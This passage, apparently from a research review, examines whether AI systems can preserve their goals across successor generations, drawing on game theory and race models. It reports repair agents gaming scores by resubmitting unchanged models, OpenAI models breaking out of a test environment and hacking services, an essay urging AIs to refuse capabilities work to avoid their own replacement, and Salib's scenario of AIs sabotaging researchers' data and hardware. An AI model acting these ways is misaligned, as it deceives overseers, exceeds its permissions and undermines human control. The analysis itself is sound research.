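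Inconsistent figures are also a reason for caution. The paper puts the share of tasks that settled before the limit at 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. It counts 3,780 cycles, exactly 20 for each of the 189 tasks, although most tasks supposedly settled after about eight. Sahoo and colleagues expect that a model without their safeguards would have drifted further, but they don't report running one, so the results don't show how much improvement the safeguards prevented. The study provides evidence about the ability to detect and stop drift, but doesn't report how much time the safeguards take.

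### Automated researchers that repair other models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a clearer measure of the resources needed for checking. The researchers set AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small models, including deception, seeking power, and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. It then received a score and proposed another method. A separate check disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

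For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the graphics processors. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours to propose ideas, or up to $1,200 each. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers could not test or revise their ideas, though, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it.

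One trial comes close to goal preservation between generations. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model's score on a behavioural audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

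A sixty-hour repair would lengthen each generation by about 2% for a developer that releases one every four months. If its rival skipped the repair and resources doubled each generation, as in the earlier model, the careful developer would still hold about 46% of their combined resources after ten generations. That is a fairly small loss, which gives the optimists some support.

This evidence may support only a limited conclusion. Sonnet searched for examples that raised the audit score, and the 65% comes from the same kind of audit, so the model could be worse in ways the audit misses. The early Opus had also already received some alignment training. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the repairs survive long further training on other tasks, as they would need to in a lineage.

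They also suggest that repair could fall behind capability. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days on a real task. Sonnet got through 50 attempts because each took little more than an hour. If each had required a two-day trial, running all 50 in sequence would have taken more than three months. Running them in parallel would save time, but no attempt could learn from the others.

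The repair agents also need checking. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility. Where people can't easily judge the research, an automated programme may produce a convincing safety case with a systematic error that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would then deploy the next agent with false confidence. Much of this problem didn't arise with the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied, because good tests for them already existed. Their study therefore shows that correction can be quick once somebody knows what to look for, but not how long it takes to learn what to look for.

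### The training pauses of 2026

Developers have also delayed training to improve safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for its coming model Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI has also written that securing its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

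Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that only days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had insisted it had no need to slow down. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

Epoch AI found that the median lead on its capabilities index lasted about seven weeks. A two-week pause would use up more than a quarter of such a lead, and a pause of several weeks could use up most of it. In the same model as before, if a developer paused for two weeks in every four-month generation and its rival never paused, the developer's share would fall to about 33% after ten generations, compared with 46% for the 60-hour repair.

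This comparison probably overstates the time and effort needed to preserve goals. The pauses were partly for containment, or keeping a model from doing damage whatever its goals are. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in the meantime, and some of the work on isolation won't need repeating for the next model. Staff at both companies were also securing goals that people had chosen. An AI checking its own successor might need less containment if it could read the successor's goals directly, or more if it couldn't.

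Monitoring is more likely to recur. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, a secondary account, reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the models it monitors. If those models used a quarter of a developer's computing power, monitoring them would use another 5% of that power for as long as they ran, though growth might not fall by as much.

### What nobody has measured together

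No known study measures fidelity, correction and time together over many generations of retrained models. Pu and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey. Studies of systems that reuse a revised self-improvement method focus on gains in ability, and less often test whether constraints survive and human intervention still works.

| Study | Longest sequence of versions | Did training change the weights between versions? | Time or money reported for checking |
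| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stroganov | 101 prompts | No | None |
| Menon and colleagues | One handover | No | None |
| Hao and Ho | Imaginary successors only | No | None |
| Cloud and colleagues | Teacher to student | Yes | None |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Up to 20 cycles | No | Number of cycles |
| Chen and colleagues | One repaired model at a time | Yes | Hours and dollars |

The studies that used long sequences did not change the models' weights, and the studies that retrained a model from one version to the next covered only one step. Neither group therefore shows whether small errors in a model's goals add up or cancel out over repeated retraining.

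To test whether a revised method of self-improvement is better, Pu and colleagues recommend continuing the same system with and without the revision, on equal budgets, and accounting for the total cost separately. Researchers could test goal checks the same way by starting two identical lineages and letting only one compare each successor with a reference copy. They would then record how much growth that lineage lost and how much drift it avoided. With half-hour training runs like those Chen and colleagues used, twenty generations would need about ten hours of training. Models small enough to retrain that quickly may be too weak to design their own successors, so a larger model would probably have to design them.

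## What agents would do if preservation is expensive

If the library AI would have to give up much of its growth to keep its goals, it can stay as it is, build a successor it can't properly check, or try to get the library across the river to slow down too.

### Declining to build a successor

In a paper first dated May 2023, Salib argued that many AIs would stay as they are. He pointed out that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI apply equally to an AI that builds one. In his example, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel AI starts to dismantle the paperclip AI's hardware, and destroys the paperclip AI when it tries to intervene.

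An AI might still improve itself if it didn't recognise this danger, or if it knew how to align a successor with its own goals. Salib therefore thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger and align a successor.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
| --- | --- |
| Improve, recognise the danger, align | Improves until it recognises the danger, then pauses until it can align |
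| Improve, align, recognise the danger | Improves without a pause |
| Recognise the danger, improve, align | Doesn't improve until it can align |
| Recognise the danger, align, improve | Doesn't improve until it has learned to do both |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib considers the third order by far the most likely. To recognise the danger, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs the same knowledge and enough expertise to go beyond the best existing designs. Aligning the result is probably harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with chosen goals. Humans fit this pattern, since most can understand the danger, few can advance the technology and none has solved alignment. He predicts that progress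 will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

An agent wouldn't pause in this way if it could align a successor before it could build a better one. But that order would be likely only if alignment were easier than improvement, and then preserving goals wouldn't be expensive.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion with an economic model built on narrower assumptions. He imagines a "jungle" where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that to gain power it must switch on a specialist in power. A paperclip AI that did this would lose its resources to the specialist and make no more paperclips, so it leaves the specialist off. It still uses research AIs, because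 they can't take anything from it.

The paperclip AI could try ordering the power specialist to hand over whatever it gains. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had enough power, so it would keep using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. He accepts that his result fails if an AI can commit its improved self to its original goals. In his model, then, the AI holds back from improving itself only because it can't preserve those goals.

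A comment on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an online essay written largely for future AI systems, describes a tabletop exercise in which the AIs refused to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the results. The AIs all had goals their makers hadn't intended. However, people played the AIs, so the exercise is mainly evidence that people find this reasoning natural.

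### Why the pause might not last

Many improvements don't require a new mind. The library AI could move to faster machines, add a search engine, or swap its sorting program for one it can prove equivalent. Salib replies that an AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to improve its hardware, which people would be more likely to notice. But an AI whose owners want it to run faster wouldn't need to hide the upgrade. Each safe improvement might also make the AI better at checking the next one, so many small improvements could add up to a large one.

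Caution may also delay AIs with complex goals more than AIs with simple ones. An AI that wants only paperclips might easily confirm that an improved version wants them too, while an AI that cares about readers, authors and old bindings has more to check. If so, AIs with simple goals would become more capable while the others voluntarily paused. But the difference could be small if the main difficulty is getting a more capable system to adopt any chosen goal, because a complex goal may then not be much harder to pass on than a simple one.

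The pause also works only if almost every AI takes part. If 100 AIs can build a successor, and each independently has a 99% chance of declining, there is a 63% chance that at least one goes ahead. That AI may care about its goals but be wrong about what its successor will want. It could also be an ordinary language-model agent that somebody has told to speed up some code. Such an agent is unlikely to ask whether the code will train a rival.

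An AI that expects someone else to go ahead has less reason to decline. In the earlier example, the library AI achieved 100 points a year, a faithful replacement 150 and an unfaithful one 40, so building the replacement was worthwhile only at a fidelity above about 55%. Now suppose that if the AI declines, a rival has an even chance of taking over the collection and would achieve 20 points by the same measure, while building the replacement would prevent the takeover. Declining is then worth 60 points on average, and building is worthwhile at any fidelity above about 18%. If the rival is otherwise certain to take over, the library AI should build the replacement even if its goals are sure to be lost.

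Many AIs may have poor prospects whatever they do, because their developers intend to replace them. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* argues that AIs should therefore refuse to help, since they would be building their own replacements. One commenter drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that early AIs might be treated so badly that they would rather gamble. Developers may also be able to train refusals out of a model. According to Salib, GPT-4 could already explain the danger that more capable AIs pose to other AIs, yet Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. This suggests that an AI can understand the danger and keep working, though it doesn't refute a prediction about AIs that decide for themselves.

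### Building one anyway

*Self-improvement races* (Caspar Oesterheld, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) describes what could happen when several AIs compete. An AI that accepts improvements that will probably work has many more to choose from than one that accepts only those certain to work, so it can advance faster.

Better methods of proof can't remove this advantage completely. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a particular property, if that property is one that some programs have and others don't. Pursuing a particular goal is such a property.

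The essay compares such AIs to countries racing to build the first advanced AI. How much risk a country takes depends partly on how much worse a disaster would be than a rival's victory. Most people would probably prefer a foreign government's values to those of an AI that nobody controls. Two AIs might have far less in common than two countries do. If the library AI's rival wants only paperclips, the rival's victory may leave no more books than a botched successor would, so the library AI has little to lose by taking risks.

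*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a formula for this effect. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

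Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which it would do with probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so

*s* = *µ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

The same model can describe AIs building successors if *s* represents fidelity and a disaster means a successor with goals that none of the competitors values. If *µ* is 0.5, the AIs' choices are as follows.

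| Enmity | Fidelity with two AIs | Fidelity with ten AIs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 5% |

With two AIs and an enmity of 1, each can expect a value of only 0.125, although both would get 0.5 if both chose full fidelity. But if one chose full fidelity, the other could get about 0.66 by cutting its own fidelity to 75%, leaving the first with 0.125.

The model has a single race with a single winner, so it may exaggerate the pressure on an AI with a lead. A commenter under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* guessed that an AI a few months ahead could restrict itself to fairly careful improvements and still pull away, because it would always be working from a higher level of capability. This is plausible if care slows an AI down only slightly, but a large slowdown would soon use up a lead of a few months.

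### Unclaimed resources and unfamiliar designs

The person who set out the five-step argument used the idea of a boundary to explain why the best level of fidelity might be lower near unclaimed resources and new designs. The boundary could be physical, such as the edge of an empty region of space, or a new class of ideas, such as an unexplored kind of processor. Far from any boundary, the supply of resources is fixed, so the average agent can't grow. Near one, agents can grow quickly, and those that grab the most resources will have the most successors.

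The growth model supports part of this conjecture. When resources double every generation, a 5% delay leaves the careful lineage with about 3.6% of the combined resources after its rival's 100th generation. When resources grow by only 2% per generation, it still has about 48%. But checks that only use up a fixed proportion of growth do the same harm whether resources are plentiful or scarce.

Opportunities to expand may not run out soon, because an area that one kind of AI has barely exploited could look ideal to a more sophisticated kind.

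### Programs that can read each other

Even rivals with very different goals might agree to be careful. CLR's essay suggests that AIs could be better than people at negotiating compromises. Salib says they might do this by letting each other read their code, which would reveal their plans. He also expects only a few AIs to be able to improve themselves at first, which would make agreement easier than it is among several dozen human laboratories.

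Suppose the two AIs in the race can choose only between fidelities of 100% and 75%. Whichever one the rival chooses, an AI does better with 75%. It gets 0.66 instead of 0.5 if the rival chooses 100%, and 0.375 instead of 0.125 if the rival chooses 75%. Yet both would be better off if both chose 100%, since each would get 0.5 rather than 0.375. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and promising to choose 100% would not help because each AI gains by breaking the promise.

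Programs can do better if they read each other's source code before acting. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) notes that inspecting code lets players make credible commitments that they can't make in ordinary one-off games.

One such program is CliqueBot, an example in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). It cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. A player facing CliqueBot can't gain by submitting a different program, but two versions of CliqueBot that differ only by a comma will defect against each other.

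DupocBot is more flexible. It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that two DupocBots cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, though one might expect them to defect because each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

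Two programs that each cooperate on finding a proof that the other will cooperate do end up cooperating. This follows from Löb's theorem, which also stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successors in general. Let φ be the statement that both programs cooperate. If φ has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, so φ will be true. Anyone who can read the two programs can prove this implication, so φ itself has a proof, by Löb's theorem. The full argument uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

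Other cooperative programs use simulation. One cooperates outright with a small probability *ε*, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Two copies of this program simulate each other until one simulation cooperates outright, after 1/*ε* steps on average, and every earlier simulation then copies it. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that this program also cooperates with programs that search for proofs. So the two libraries' AIs could in principle cooperate even if they had different makers and methods.

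### What rivals can verify

These results depend on agents being able to read each other's programs, and on those programs controlling what the agents do. Critch and colleagues assume that each institution can fully see the other's "true operating procedures". A rival could show one program and run another, or build a successor on hidden machines. Salib concedes in a footnote that understanding another AI's code may be a hard problem. When Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about their opponents, the programs cooperated less.

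Suppose the library AI wants to confirm that its rival cares about its successors' goals. If the rival is a trained network, the library AI has to find that concern among billions of parameters. Tools that could do this might also let each AI check its own successor, which would make preserving goals much easier. An agreement that depends on reading goals is therefore hardest to verify when preservation is difficult because goals are unreadable.

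The libraries could instead agree that every replacement must spend three years in a single branch before taking over. Trustees could verify this without understanding the AI. An indifferent AI could complete the trial and ignore the results, but it would still lose three years, so its indifference would no longer make it faster. The agreement has to impose the same delay on both libraries, whether or not both care about the results.

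Sharing the wrong information could make the race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with an enmity of 1 and *µ* at 0.5 have a 25% chance of success when neither team knows either team's capability, but only about 17% when both teams know both capabilities, because a leader takes more risk when its rival is close behind. The libraries would do better to reveal their rules and test records without revealing how capable their latest designs are, although separating the two may be hard.

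The agreement must also outlast the AIs that made it. Even CliqueBot would defect against its partner's successor if the successor had different code. Each AI could promise that its successor will accept the same terms, but an AI that can't pass on its goals may not be able to pass on that promise either. Outside inspectors and penalties would make the agreement depend less on each new AI's goals.

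### Expensive preservation under an enforced agreement

Suppose preserving goals takes 10% of a lineage's growth in every generation. Without an agreement, a careful lineage would eventually have almost nothing compared with an indifferent one. But if the two start with equal resources, and an agreement either makes both do the same checks or takes 10% of growth from any lineage that skips them, both grow at the same rate and each keeps half of their combined resources.

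After ten generations, both lineages still have only about 35% of the resources they would have had without the checks or the penalty. But the careful lineage hasn't fallen behind, and its goals can survive for as long as its checks and the agreement work. So the high cost of preserving goals isn't enough by itself to make them erode.

The penalty has to remove the advantage of cheating. A lineage that secretly skips the checks grows about 11% faster than the others, so its expected loss from penalties must be at least 10% of its resources in each generation. If inspectors have an even chance of catching it, they need to take at least a fifth of what it has. If they catch it only one time in twenty, cheating is still an advantage on average even if they take everything.

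An agreement among AIs also won't hold for long if people keep building more capable AIs outside it. Salib imagines AIs stopping them by spoiling researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware. That might protect the AIs' goals, but people would then have lost control over AI development.

### Cheap preservation with unequal resources

Now suppose agents can preserve their goals without giving anything up, and every successor has exactly the same goals as its maker. The overall mix of goals can still change because some lineages gain resources and others lose them.

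For example, the library AI might spend 5% of its resources in each generation on repairing books, while its rival reinvests everything. If the two are otherwise equal, the library AI's share falls from 50% to 37% after ten generations and to about 0.6% after a hundred. It could copy the rival's strategy and repair the books later, but strategy stealing works best for goals that can be postponed, and many of the books would have fallen apart by then.

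Force could change the mix of goals much faster. In Gans's jungle model, an AI that is stronger than everyone else takes all the resources, provided it can always use more. If a hundred lineages with different goals start with equal resources and one becomes the strongest, the share of resources serving its goals rises from 1% to 100%, even though no lineage's goals have changed. Copying goals perfectly wouldn't prevent this. Defence and alliances could, but Gans assumes that using power requires no resources and that weaker agents can't form coalitions, which makes a takeover easy.

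A goal could lose its influence through luck alone, even if preserving it takes few resources. Suppose two lineages of agents copy their different goals perfectly and start with equal shares of a fixed supply of resources. In each generation, a fair coin toss moves one percentage point of the total from one lineage to the other. If a lineage with nothing can't recover, one of them will eventually have everything, after 2,500 generations on average. Perfect copying might even make the loss harder to reverse, because the winner's successors would never drift back towards the goal that had disappeared.
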